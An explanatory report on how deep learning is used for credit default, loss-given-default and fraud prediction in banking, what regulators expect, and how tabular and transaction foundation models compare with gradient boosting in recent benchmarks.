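# Deep learning in financial risk and fraud detection: how reliable it is and what regulators accept

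## What do banks use these models for, and how is a good one recognised?

Banks, card issuers and payment companies use statistical models to estimate the risk that a borrower will stop repaying, that a card payment comes from a thief, or that an account is used to hide the proceeds of crime. Deep learning is one way to build these models. It uses a neural network with many layers (hence "deep"). Each layer consists of simple units that combine the numbers they receive according to a set of weights, which a training procedure sets from past cases.

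Two older methods compete with deep learning. A scorecard, usually a logistic regression, adds or subtracts points for each characteristic of an applicant. Gradient boosting adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used versions.

Regulators care about these models because a wrong estimate can lead a bank to refuse someone credit, freeze a customer's money or hold too little capital. How far a bank can safely rely on a complex model depends on the decision, and most regulated uses involve one of four decisions.

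### Four decisions

To decide whether to grant credit, a lender estimates the applicant's probability of default (PD), the chance that the borrower fails to repay within a set period, often 12 months. Lenders commonly count a borrower as in default once a payment is 90 days late. A lender therefore waits a year or more to learn whether its estimates were right, and the economy may have changed by then. It never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its repayment records cover only those whom an earlier model or loan officer accepted. Applicants may also have a right to an explanation. In the United States, a lender must give anyone it refuses an adverse action notice, which states the specific reasons.

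Speed matters less in credit scoring, and there is usually time for a person to read the file. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, held workshops with 13 banks in 2025. According to *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the banks' credit-scoring models supported human decisions, though the banks sometimes automated decisions on small retail loans. The banks disagreed on what human involvement meant, and for some it meant only explaining a decision to a customer who asked.

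A card issuer has milliseconds to approve or decline a purchase, so no person can review it first. If the purchase was fraudulent, the issuer often finds out within weeks, when the cardholder disputes the charge. Fraudsters test the system with small payments and adapt their methods to what gets through, so last year's fraud is an imperfect guide to this year's. False alarms also cost money, because each one turns away an honest customer. The banks in the ECB workshops described using real-time models to detect fraudulent transactions, account takeover, identity fraud and loan fraud, and to raise alerts for expert investigators to follow up.

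Banks use these models to raise **anti-money laundering (AML) alerts**. The law requires banks to detect and report funds that come from crime. A single transfer seldom reveals laundering, because launderers usually split money into unremarkable amounts and pass it through many accounts, some at other banks. Reliable labels are scarce, because banks often never learn whether the police confirmed the suspicions they reported, and undetected laundering is recorded as normal business. A model trained on past alerts may therefore learn to detect what investigators used to find suspicious rather than actual laundering.

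**Estimating capital and provisions.** Banks set aside provisions for the losses they expect and hold capital against losses beyond those. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) lists three uses of probability of default (PD) estimates: loan pricing, capital requirements under the international Basel framework, and provisions under the accounting standard IFRS 9. The estimates must be right on average because the bank adds them up across a portfolio. If a model ranks borrowers correctly but understates every PD, a bank can still use it to accept the safest three-quarters of its applicants, but would hold too little capital if it relied on the same estimates.

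The sum rests on a simple formula:

expected loss = PD × LGD × amount exposed

Loss given default (LGD), the share of the amount owed that the lender loses if the borrower defaults, is hard to predict. Baesens and colleagues note that LGD figures tend to cluster around two peaks, for instance where a portfolio mixes secured and unsecured loans. They also note that researchers have studied LGD less than probability of default (PD), possibly because few datasets are public.

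### One applicant, three models

Ana, an invented applicant, asks for a loan of €10,000. She has held her job for four years, uses 80% of the limit on her credit cards, and missed one payment in the past year. The numbers that follow are also invented, and real models use many more characteristics.

In a simple scorecard, every applicant starts with 600 points. Four years in a job adds 15, high card use takes away 20, and a missed payment takes away 15. All three apply to Ana, so she scores 580. The lender has scaled the points so that 600 means odds of 20 to 1 that the borrower repays, and every 20 points doubles or halves the odds. At 580 the odds are 10 to 1, so Ana's probability of default (PD) is 1/11, or 9.1%. A missed payment takes away 15 points regardless of what else is in the applicant's file. This makes the score easy to explain, but the scorecard can't reflect that a missed payment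 may matter more for some applicants than for others.

*Gradient boosting* starts from the average borrower, whose PD is 5%. It works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of default, because contributions on that scale can be added. A PD of 5% corresponds to −2.94. The first tree separates borrowers with a missed payment from the rest and adds 0.50 for Ana. The second adds another 0.60 because she has missed a payment *and* uses more than 70% of her card limit. The third subtracts 0.15 for her steady job. The total is −1.99, which converts back to a PD of 12%. A working model would have hundreds of trees, each making a smaller correction. In training, the algorithm fits each new tree to the gap between the earlier trees' predictions and past borrowers' actual outcomes.

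A neural network takes Ana's data as numbers: 0.4 for the job (four years as a fraction of ten), 0.8 for card use and 1 for the missed payment. One unit in the first layer doubles the card use, adds the missed payment and subtracts 1.6, replacing any negative result with zero. For Ana that gives 1.6 + 1 − 1.6 = 1. The unit would have given zero if she had missed no payment, or if she had missed one but used only 30% of her limit, so it responds to the combination of high card use and a missed payment. Another unit passes on the job figure, 0.4. The final unit computes −3.0 + 1.2 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −2.0, again in log-odds, which gives a PD of 11.9%. Training produces these units without anyone designing them by hand. It starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time, in whichever direction reduces the error on past loans.

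Unlike the scorecard, the tree model and the network both learned to give a late payment more weight when the borrower has little room left on her cards. A scorecard's developer could add a special characteristic for that combination, but would have to think of it first. With an LGD of 60%, the expected loss on Ana's loan is about €545 under the scorecard and €720 under the boosted trees. A lender with a cut-off at a PD of 10% would accept her under the scorecard and refuse her under either of the other models. It would then have to tell her why, although those models don't assign a fixed number of points to her card use or her missed payment.

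Since about 2022, researchers have developed another kind of network, the tabular foundation model, which is trained in advance on very many tables. It predicts Ana's PD when given the lender's past loans as examples.

### Ranking, catching and calibration

Ana's loan alone can't show whether 12% was a better estimate than 9.1%, because she will either repay or not. Lenders therefore judge a model on thousands of cases, and they commonly use several measures because a model can do well on one and badly on another.

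AUC measures how well a model ranks cases by risk. It is the chance that the model gives a random bad case a higher risk score than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every PD leaves AUC unchanged. Calibration measures how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model assigns a PD of 4% to 1,000 borrowers, about 40 of them should default.

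The following portfolio, also invented, has good ranking and bad calibration.

| Grade | Borrowers | PD stated by the model | Defaults predicted | Defaults observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | 10 |
| B | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 20 |
| C | 1,000 | 4% | 40 | 80 |
| D | 1,000 | 16% | 160 | 320 |
| Total | 4,000 | | 215 | 430 |

The grades are in the right order and the AUC of 0.82 is respectable for credit, but every PD is half what it should be. If each borrower owes €10,000 and the LGD is 60%, the model predicts losses of €1.29 million and the bank loses €2.58 million. The opposite failure is also easy to produce. A model that gave all 4,000 borrowers a PD of 10.75% would predict the total of 430 defaults exactly, but its AUC would be 0.5 and it would be useless for choosing among them. This is why regulators, as Baesens and colleagues observe, stress both calibration and the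 ability to separate good borrowers from bad, and expect banks to check their predictions against outcomes.

Such checks need defaults, and some portfolios have hardly any. Suppose a bank has 200 loans to large companies, each with a stated PD of 0.5%, so it expects one default a year. If the true PD were twice as high and the companies defaulted independently, there would still be a 13% chance of no defaults in a given year. A year without defaults is therefore weak evidence about whether the PDs are right, whatever kind of model produced them.

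Fraud is so rare that accuracy, the share of all cases a model classifies correctly, is useless for judging a fraud model. Suppose an issuer handles a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. A model that flags nothing is right 99.9% of the time. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent cases that the model flags. If a model flags 2,000 of these payments and 800 of them are fraudulent, its precision is 40% and its recall is 80%.

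A cruder model might also catch 800 frauds but wrongly flag 1% of the honest payments, compared with 0.12% for the first model. Its recall is the same, and the two models may look nearly alike on AUC, because AUC depends on the share of honest payments flagged, which is still small. But 1% of 999,000 is 9,990 honest payments, and precision drops from 40% to about 7%. Researchers who study fraud therefore often prefer PR-AUC, a single summary of precision across all levels of recall. A model that guesses at random has a PR-AUC equal to the share of bad cases, here 0.001, so a score of 0.3, which would be very poor as an AUC, may be a strong result.

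Precision also depends on how common fraud is in the test data, which makes some published figures hard to compare. If testers discard most of the honest payments, so that one in ten of those left is fraudulent, the cruder model's precision rises from 7% to 90% with no change to the model. For money laundering, nobody knows how many cases the bank missed, so any figure for recall measures only the share of known cases that the model caught.

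The threshold at which a bank refuses a loan or stops a payment is a business decision that the bank has to make and defend. It depends on what each kind of mistake costs, and none of these measures determines it.

### How widely banks use them

Official surveys show that nearly all large banks use some form of AI, but give less detail about which form they use and for which tasks. The European Banking Authority (EBA) reports that 92% of EU banks deploy AI. Its *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) lists credit scoring, fraud detection, anti-money laundering (AML) and risk modelling among the uses, along with taking minutes and answering customers, but does not give a share for each use.

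The United Kingdom has the longest series of surveys. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents the bank's fourth survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, the conduct regulator. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the 196 firms that responded were using AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators warned that changes in the sample and questions limit the comparison. The 2024 edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), had 118 respondents, 50 of them UK banks, and gives more detail by task. In that survey, 33% of firms used AI for fraud detection, and another 31% expected to within three years. Gradient boosting made up 32% of all reported uses, compared with 10% for transformers, the kind of neural network behind chatbots.

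Worldwide, the figures for fraud detection and credit risk modelling are closer together, at 58% and 54% in the Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Both figures include pilot projects and cover financial technology firms as well as established institutions, so they overstate what a typical bank relies on.

The ECB's figures suggest a wider gap between credit scoring and fraud detection among the large banks it supervises. Ten banks in its workshops used AI for credit scoring, about 67% of all the significant banks that did so in production. Ten used it for fraud detection, about 26% of the significant banks that did so in production. This implies that roughly 15 significant banks had AI in production for credit scoring and 38 for fraud detection. About 110 banks reported data for 2024, so the shares would be about one in seven for credit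 scoring and one in three for fraud detection.

All of these percentages depend on what a bank counts as AI. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, note that it was not yet clear whether logistic regression, the basis of most scorecards, counts as AI under the EU's AI Act. Among their 13 workshop banks, models built from decision trees were the main choice for both credit scoring and fraud detection, while neural networks were used mainly for fraud detection. The banks supplied this information themselves, and Singh and colleagues caution against generalising from so small a sample.

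Firms remain wary of letting software act alone. The 2026 UK survey covered AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. DIGIT reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions had deployed agents, but no more than 9% used or planned to use them for steps such as initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers.

Banks have long used neural networks for fraud and scorecards for credit. In the early 1990s, HNC Software introduced Falcon, which used a neural network to score card transactions for fraud. Card issuers adopted it widely, while credit departments kept their scorecards. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, bought HNC in 2002 and has sold both kinds of model since then.

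The law is one possible reason why deep learning took hold in fraud detection and not in credit. A lender may have to give a refused applicant specific reasons and satisfy a supervisor under rules on model risk, which is the potential for harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. If these requirements are the obstacle, lenders may be giving up accuracy in exchange for explanations. The other possibility is that neural networks add little when the data are a single row of facts about each applicant, and do better with a fast stream of transactions and plentiful labels. In that case, looser rules would change little. The workshop banks offer slight support for the second explanation, because their fraud teams also mostly chose decision trees even though they don't have to send adverse action notices.

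## Do neural networks predict default better than older methods?

Until about 2025, research on credit data mostly found that neural networks add little when each borrower is a single row of data. In a large 2026 comparison, a newer kind of network, pretrained on millions of artificial tables, slightly outperformed boosted trees. Its advantage is largest when a lender has few loans or few defaults, but it tends to underestimate the probability of default.

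### Why boosted trees led for so long

Three comparisons did much to establish gradient boosting as the standard against which other methods are judged: a 2015 benchmark of credit-scoring methods by Lessmann and colleagues, a 2021 study of deep learning for credit scoring by Gunnarsson and colleagues, and a 2022 comparison on general tabular data by Grinsztajn and colleagues. Baesens and colleagues summarise this research as showing that ensembles of trees, above all gradient boosting, usually beat neural networks trained on the same table, often with less computing and tuning. Gunnarsson and colleagues argued that deep learning's promise in credit lay in new kinds of data, such as text, rather than in the scoring model itself. PRAGMA, a network that the financial technology company Revolut trained on raw account histories, is a later example of that approach.

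Credit tables are awkward for neural networks because they mix incomes, ages, product codes and yes-or-no answers, all on different scales, and because a column in one lender's table may have no counterpart in another's. A network trained on one collection of photographs can reuse much of what it has learned on another, but this kind of transfer long failed for tables. Decision trees don't need transfer, and the different scales don't affect them because each split depends only on whether one column is above or below some value.

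The early case for deep networks came from mortgage data. *Deep Learning for Mortgage Risk* (Sirignano, Sadhwani and Giesecke, 2016) covers more than 120 million US mortgages made between 1995 and 2014, about 70% of the national total, with 272 variables and 3.5 billion monthly observations. Its network estimates the chance that a loan moves from one state to another within a month. The states are current, 30, 60 or 90 days late, in foreclosure, repossessed and paid off early.

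The study compared networks with zero, one, three, five and seven hidden layers, which are the layers between input and output. A network with no hidden layer is a logistic regression. On loans outside the training data, five layers fitted best with dropout and three fitted best without it. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. Adding the first hidden layer brought the largest single improvement.

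That first layer lets the network represent nonlinear effects. A borrower with no late payments in the past year had less than a 0.5% chance of falling behind in a given month, compared with about 4% after one late payment and 7% after two. The loan's interest rate strongly affected the risk of late payment for borrowers with credit scores below 650, but hardly affected it for those above 800. The improvement over the linear model was greatest for early repayment, not default.

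Sirignano and colleagues measured their deep network's gains against a linear model. Their results are good evidence that mortgage risk is non-linear. They are only weak evidence that a lender needs a deep network to capture it, because boosted trees can also represent non-linear effects.

### How a tabular foundation model works

A conventional network starts from random weights and learns from one lender's loans. A tabular foundation model has already done its learning elsewhere:

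1. A program invents a rule that links some columns to an outcome. Usually the rule is a random structural causal model, a set of variables in which some determine others through formulas and chance.
2. The program generates a table from this rule and hides the outcome in some of the rows.
3. The network reads the table, including the rows with visible outcomes, and predicts the hidden ones. The training procedure compares these predictions with the true values and adjusts the weights. It does this for millions of tables, each with a different rule.
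4. The developers then fix the weights. A lender supplies its past loans with their outcomes, known as the context, together with new applicants. The network returns a probability of default (PD) for each applicant in a single pass, with no further training.

In the fourth step, the network uses attention, a calculation that adds information from every past loan to each applicant's row, giving more weight to the loans it rates as relevant. Because the network was trained on many rules, it can use the past loans to infer which rules are plausible for this lender.

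A small invented example shows the logic. Suppose only two rules are possible and both are equally likely at the start. Under one, borrowers with a missed payment default 10% of the time, and under the other, 20%. The lender's records contain 20 borrowers with a missed payment, of whom four defaulted. That result is 2.4 times as likely under the 20% rule, so the probability of that rule rises from 50% to 71%. The prediction for a new borrower with a missed payment averages the two:

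0.71 × 20% + 0.29 × 10% = 17%

With 200 such borrowers and 40 defaults, the 20% rule would be about 7,000 times as likely as the other, and the prediction would be almost exactly 20%. The starting assumptions therefore matter much only when the lender has few loans.

This is Bayesian inference, and the general formula sums over every rule that the training program could invent:

PD = sum of (probability of the rule, given past loans × PD under the rule)

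No computer could calculate that sum directly for millions of rules, so the network learns to approximate the answer. *TabPFN* (2025), a paper for statisticians, explains the method this way. In the paper's tests, the model sometimes beat LASSO, a standard linear method, even on data that met LASSO's assumptions.

The approximation depends on how well the invented rules match real borrowers. If borrowers behave in ways that the artificial tables rarely contain, both the ranking and the probabilities can be less accurate. Baesens and colleagues call this an acute concern in credit, where underwriting policies and recovery processes vary between lenders. Some developers therefore add real tables to the training data.

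The first TabPFN model was also limited to small datasets. It accepted only 1,000 rows and 100 columns, and its computation grew with the square of the number of rows. TabICL, a rival line of models, compresses each row into a short list of numbers before comparing rows. The third generation of TabPFN adopted this method, and its developers report in *TabPFN-3* (2026) that it handles a million rows.

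### The 2026 benchmark

Baesens and colleagues tested whether this training on artificial tables helps with real credit data. An earlier version of their study, *Foundation models for credit risk prediction. A game changer?*, appeared in May 2026. The current version compares 33 methods of predicting default on 14 datasets, and 27 methods of predicting loss given default (LGD) on seven. The 14 datasets used for default range from 1,000 to 532,428 loans, with default rates from 6.7% to 40%.

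The researchers divided each dataset into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing. They tuned the conventional methods by trying 20 settings for each but left the foundation models at their defaults, so any advantage from tuning went to the conventional methods.

The table gives the average results for selected methods. R² is the share of the variation in losses that a model accounts for. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average loss scores 0.

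| Method | Type | AUC for default | R² for LGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | Tabular foundation model | 0.764 | 0.537 |
| TabICLv2 | Tabular foundation model | 0.760 | 0.530 |
| CatBoost | Gradient boosting | 0.750 | 0.487 |
| T2G-Former | Network trained on each dataset | 0.749 | 0.416 |
| LightGBM | Gradient boosting | 0.747 | 0.454 |
| RealMLP | Network trained on each dataset | 0.742 | 0.450 |
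| Mitra | Tabular foundation model | 0.723 | 0.166 |
| Logistic or linear regression | Linear | 0.715 | 0.343 |

TabPFN-3 leads CatBoost by an average of 0.014 in predicting default, compared with CatBoost's 0.035 lead over logistic regression. Based on these averages, a lender that still uses a logistic regression scorecard would get most of the available improvement by switching to boosted trees such as CatBoost. TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost is wider for loss given default (LGD).

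The small lead for default is fairly consistent. Foundation models had the highest AUC in 81.4% of the 70 tests (five parts of each of 14 datasets). TabPFN-3 ranked first in 35.7% of the tests, TabICLv2 in 30.0%, and CatBoost in 5.7%. TabPFN-3 also had a higher average AUC than CatBoost on 13 of the 14 datasets. For loss given default (LGD), foundation models ranked first in 74.3% of 35 tests, and TabPFN-3 had a higher average R² than CatBoost on six of the seven datasets.

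TabPFN-3 had a high share of wins, but its advantage over CatBoost may be too small to matter. A Bayesian test that treated AUC gaps below 0.01 as negligible gave a 57% probability that TabPFN-3 was better than CatBoost and a 43% probability that the two were practically equal. The probability that TabPFN-3 was better than logistic regression was 87%.

Foundation models do not always predict well. Mitra had the lowest R² of all 27 methods for loss given default (LGD), and the original TabPFN was among the weakest methods for predicting default. TabICLv2 was the best method on five default datasets but came 29th out of 33 on another. A bank would still have to test a particular model on its own loans.

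Two further experiments varied the number of borrowers and defaulters in the data. In one, the researchers cut nine large default datasets to between 100 and 30,000 borrowers. In the other, they removed defaulters from six large datasets until the default rate fell from 15% to 0.25%.

| Condition | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 borrowers | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
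| 30,000 borrowers | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.754 | – |
| 15% default rate | 0.783 | 0.778 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| 0.25% default rate | 0.718 | 0.715 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost shrinks from 0.023 with 750 borrowers to 0.009 with 30,000, as the Bayesian account predicts. The lead grows to 0.035 when defaults are rarest, and even logistic regression then beats CatBoost. For loss given default (LGD), the lead shrinks more steeply as the data grows. With 130 defaulted loans, TabPFN-3 reached an R² of 0.449 and CatBoost 0.325, but with 4,600 they reached 0.576 and 0.550.

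These experiments were less favourable to CatBoost than the main benchmark, because the researchers switched off tuning for every method. The results for the rarest defaults also rest on little data. The smallest of the six datasets, on Taiwanese credit cards, has about 23,400 borrowers who repaid, so a default rate of 0.25% leaves about 59 defaulters, or 12 in each test set. Baesens and colleagues also point out that deleting defaulters from a consumer portfolio doesn't turn it into a portfolio of large companies that rarely fail.

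### Better ranking, but probabilities that are too low

Baesens and colleagues also compared each model's average predicted probability of default with the share of borrowers who defaulted. TabPFN-3 understated the default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average. TabICLv2 understated it in 13, and its average error was 0.68 points. CatBoost's error was in the cautious direction: it overstated the rate by 1.27 points on average, though not in every dataset. Logistic regression was off by 0.08 points.

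For a bank that sets aside provisions, an error of this size is expensive. On €1 billion of loans with an LGD of 45%, it hides

€1,000,000,000 × 0.0142 × 0.45 = €6.4 million

of expected loss. The calculation assumes that the bias would be the same 1.42 points in the bank's own portfolio. Default rates in the benchmark averaged about 22%, far above those of an ordinary mortgage book. Expected loss at that rate would be about €99 million, so the model would miss around 6% of it. If the bias shrinks in proportion to the default rate, a portfolio with 2% defaults would have an expected loss of €9 million and a hidden loss of about €0.6 million. The benchmark doesn't establish which assumption is closer to the truth.

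Despite this bias, TabPFN-3 had the best average Brier score in the study. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment). It rewards separating risky from safe borrowers as well as getting the overall level of the probabilities right, so a model that separates borrowers well can score best even when its average predicted probability is too low. A bank that chose its model by Brier score alone would miss this bias.

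Baesens and colleagues reply that banks don't normally use raw model output for this purpose. The standard practice is to rank borrowers with the model, then set the level of the default probabilities in a separate calibration step. Platt scaling, a common method, fits a logistic curve that converts the model's scores into observed default rates. Isotonic regression fits a series of rising steps instead. Neither method reverses the order of any two borrowers. The researchers still call the bias a serious concern for an internal rating model used in risk management.

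Recalibration works well for a large consumer portfolio, where thousands of defaults give the bank enough data to estimate the right level of default risk. It works less well for portfolios with few defaults, where foundation models have their greatest advantage. A bank with a handful of defaults can't estimate a correction precisely, just as it can't tell from one year with few defaults whether its probabilities of default (PDs) were right. Baesens and colleagues leave open whether recalibration still works with few defaults and whether it lasts as the economy changes.

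The average errors for LGD were much smaller. TabPFN-3 understated losses by 0.35 points and CatBoost by 0.58, but for one portfolio TabPFN-3's estimate was 2.92 points too low.

### Would the ranking hold on next year's loans?

Lenders have to predict how future loans will turn out, but cross-validation mixes old and new loans, so a model in the benchmark may have learned from loans made after the ones it had to predict. If the economy changed in between, the test is easier than the prediction lenders actually have to make. The datasets also lack outcomes for applicants whom lenders refused.

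*Beyond IID* (2026) examines how the choice of test split affects results across many fields. It gives the example of two people who work on the same fraud data. One looks for fraud among past transactions, so a random split is a fair test. The other wants to stop new fraud as it happens and has to test on later transactions, because a random split would overstate the model's performance. Credit approval resembles the second task.

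The study tests 11 methods on 142 datasets, with the data split by time where the application calls for it. Foundation models did well on tables of up to 100,000 training rows, but tuned trees and conventional networks beat them on larger ones. They also fell behind on grouped data, where the test contains only groups absent from training, such as new customers or a new country. Time order made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for table size. Before that adjustment, foundation models looked weaker on time-ordered datasets, 57% of which had more than 100,000 rows. Several of the researchers develop TabPFN or TabICL, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate the weaknesses.

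The *Beyond IID* result for large tables is less favourable to neural networks than that of Baesens and colleagues. In their study, TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on five of the six default datasets with more than 100,000 loans, though sometimes by very little. Its relative gain on a dataset of 150,000 borrowers was 0.4%. One possible reason for the difference is that *Beyond IID* combined several tuned versions of each conventional method into an ensemble, which made those methods harder to beat.

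How well a foundation model predicts default depends partly on how its data is prepared. Tanna, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Data Presentation Over Architecture*, tested five foundation models on two well-known public datasets: about 307,000 applications to the lender Home Credit and 533,000 loans from the US platform Lending Club. They varied which past loans each model received as context, from 1,000 to 50,000 at a time. A context with equal numbers of defaulters and non-defaulters raised the average AUC on Home Credit from 0.703 to 0.734. On Lending Club, the best strategy raised AUC by only about 0.013.

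Tanna and colleagues found that TabPFN, with 50,000 balanced examples, reached 0.786 on Home Credit, compared with 0.739 for the best conventional method, a random forest, and 0.638 for CatBoost. But in the benchmark by Baesens and colleagues, Home Credit was the only default-prediction dataset on which CatBoost beat TabPFN-3. The difference in tuning probably explains much of this disagreement, because Tanna and colleagues ran the conventional methods with default settings. Their results are therefore weak evidence of what a competent credit team could achieve with boosted trees.

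The Lending Club test was closer than the other to how a lender works, because the models were trained on loans up to June 2019 and tested on loans from the second half of that year. XGBoost stayed ahead even without tuning, with an AUC of 0.718, compared with 0.713 for TabICL and 0.705 for TabPFN, the two newer models. The test covered only one lender and six months of loans, so it can't settle which method predicts default better.

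Tanna and colleagues also report that three boosted-tree models flagged no defaulters on Home Credit. The models counted a borrower as a predicted defaulter only if the PD exceeded 50%, and in a portfolio with 8% defaults very few borrowers are that risky. A lender would choose a much lower cut-off, so the result is less serious than it sounds. Balancing the context avoids the problem by inflating the PDs. A network that treats the balanced sample as representative would give a typical borrower a PD near 50% instead of 8%. The ranking may improve, but the bank then has to correct every probability before using it for pricing or provisions.

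The choice of context becomes part of the model, so a bank would have to test and document it. A natural way to choose is to select the past loans most similar to each new applicant. *TabDivER* (2026), a study of such selection methods, warns that similar loans may be out of date if the relation between borrowers' characteristics and outcomes has changed. The study left a version of the Home Credit dataset out of its tests on time-ordered data because the table had more than 500 columns, as banks' own tables can, and that was too many for the foundation models in the study.

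Models can also perform worse when the borrower population changes. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) gave nine foundation models 2,220 home-equity credit lines as context, then tested them on 6,914 others with a different default rate. All nine ranked these borrowers less accurately than borrowers who resembled the context. Pretraining therefore did not fully protect the models from the change, but the study did not test boosted trees, so it does not show whether they would have done better.

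A pretrained model might do well on this benchmark because it was trained on the test data. Baesens and colleagues compared their datasets with the published training lists of the two models that learned from real tables. They found three overlaps, all among the default datasets, but neither model did noticeably better on the datasets it had been trained on. TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 were trained only on artificial tables, so they can't have memorised these loans. The test data could still have influenced models indirectly, since developers may have kept the designs that scored well on popular public datasets. Only two of the 14 default datasets are proprietary, compared with five of the seven for LGD.

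The way the researchers prepared wide tables may also have favoured the networks. When a dataset had more than 99 usable columns, they replaced them with at most 99 principal components, which are blends of the original columns. Boosted trees split on one column at a time and may work less well with blends. Up to five of the 21 datasets were wide enough for this treatment, including the two LGD portfolios on which TabPFN-3 had its largest relative gains over CatBoost. A bank that tested the models on its original columns might find a smaller gap.

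The models keep changing. Prior Labs, the company behind the TabPFN models, released TabPFN-3.5 in September 2026 (*Changelog*, 2026), and Jäger, Erickson and colleagues (2026) describe it in a technical report, *TabPFN-3.5*. In November, Prior Labs announced better predictions on large datasets, where independent lenders would most want to see new tests. A bank must also check after each update that its results still hold.

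### What better ranking is worth in money

Most benchmarks stop at AUC, which doesn't measure financial losses. Sirignano and colleagues estimated those losses for a five-layer neural network and a linear model. They used each model to pick the 20,000 loans most likely to stay current from a pool of 100,000 mortgages. They assumed that an investor loses 5% of the loan when a borrower repays early and 40% on a foreclosure, with smaller losses for late payment. After a year, the network's portfolio had lost 46% less than the linear model's.

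That figure is striking but is weak evidence about lending decisions, because most of the advantage came from avoiding early repayment, which costs an investor interest but isn't a default. The result also depends on the assumed 5% loss, and the comparison was again with a linear model.

A rough calculation shows what the 2026 results could mean for a lender. Suppose 100,000 people apply for loans of €10,000 each, 10% of them would default, and the lender accepts the safest 80%. Assume that the scores of good and bad borrowers each follow a bell curve of the same width. About 5,050 of the accepted borrowers would default with CatBoost's average AUC of 0.750, compared with about 4,830 with TabPFN-3's 0.764. At an LGD of 60%, the better ranking would save about €1.3 million on €800 million of lending, or 0.16%.

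A large lender would have to weigh a saving of €1.3 million a year against the costs of licences, computing and validation (the independent testing that a new model requires). The saving is also less certain for a lender of this size, because foundation models' advantage over boosted trees was smallest, and sometimes absent, on large tables. According to Tanna and colleagues, foundation models also take seconds to make a prediction that boosted trees make in milliseconds, though that delay is tolerable for a loan application.

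For a small lender, the gain in accuracy is larger but applies to fewer loans. When measured with 750 borrowers, the AUC was 0.700 for TabPFN-3 and 0.677 for CatBoost. With the other assumptions unchanged, a lender that accepts 800 out of 1,000 applicants would avoid about three defaults by using TabPFN-3 instead of CatBoost, which would save €18,000. Three defaults would matter far more in a portfolio of multimillion-euro company loans. The models' strength with scarce data could be most useful for such portfolios, but these also give a bank the fewest defaults with which to correct the models' low probabilities.

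## What is gained by training on raw transaction histories?

Banks and card networks that train neural networks on raw transaction histories report that these predict default and fraud better than their existing models. For default, the reported gains in AUC range from about 1% to 12%, and the smaller figure comes from the better-documented test. Almost all of this evidence comes from companies testing their own models on their own data. In a reproducible experiment on public data, hand-made summaries did slightly better than the network, and combining the two did best.

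Developers build a transaction foundation model by first training a network on payment or account events, without labels showing who defaulted or committed fraud, and then adapting it to a task such as credit scoring. Tabular foundation models instead take a single row of data for each borrower.

### What a summary leaves out

Most credit models use summary variables that analysts design, such as the average balance over 90 days. Suppose two applicants, Ana and Ben, both have an average balance of €1,000. Ana's balance rose steadily from €500 to €1,500, while Ben's fell from €1,500 to €500. Ben looks closer to financial trouble, but the average doesn't show the difference. An analyst can add a variable for the trend and another for the day wages arrive, but has to think of each one first. Free text, such as the description on a bank transfer, is harder to turn into variables, and developers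 often drop it.

Order and timing matter most when a payment's description is vague. At Slope, a lender to small US businesses, about a third of the money entering applicants' accounts comes as generic transfers, which could be sales, loans or the owner's money. A transfer that comes every second Friday is probably income, and if it stops, the business may have lost a customer. *CADENCE* (Wu and Huang, 2026) describes a small network that predicts when the next payment in each recurring series will arrive. Slope's older method looked for a fixed number of days between payments, so it needed several cycles of data and handled payments tied to calendar dates poorly.

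Wu and Huang replaced only these timing features in a gradient-boosting credit model. The lender could then approve 18.2% more applicants at the same loss rate. Because everything else stayed the same, the gain must come from better information about recurring payments. But the test split the data by customer rather than by date, so it is weaker evidence about next year's applicants.

In *Event sequence metric learning* (2020), Kireev, Babaev and colleagues at the Russian bank Sberbank trained a network on whole transaction histories. It learned to give similar descriptions to two stretches of the same client's transactions and different descriptions to stretches from different clients. Most newer models instead learn by restoring hidden parts of a history or predicting what comes next, which *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026) classes as event reconstruction.

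### How PRAGMA reads a history

Revolut's PRAGMA is among the largest of these models. Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) trained it on 24 billion events from 26 million users in 111 countries. The events cover 25 months between 2023 and 2025 and include payments, trades, messages from the company and activity in its app.

Each event enters the network as a set of keys and values, together with a time. An invented card payment might look like this:

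| Key | Value | What the network receives |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Card payment | One code |
| Direction | Out | One code |
| Amount | €42.50 | One code for a range of amounts, such as the 61st percentile |
| Description | Corner bakery | Several codes, one for each fragment of text |
| Time | Friday, 18:05 | Elapsed time, plus the position in the day, week and month |

A general language model would split the amount into fragments of digits, which obscures its size. PRAGMA's ranges preserve it. For elapsed time, the network uses a logarithmic scale, where *t* is the number of seconds before the customer's latest event:

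time value = 8 × ln(1 + t/8)

One minute becomes 17, one hour 49, one day 74 and one year 121, so the network can distinguish a minute from an hour without needing enormous numbers for events from years ago.

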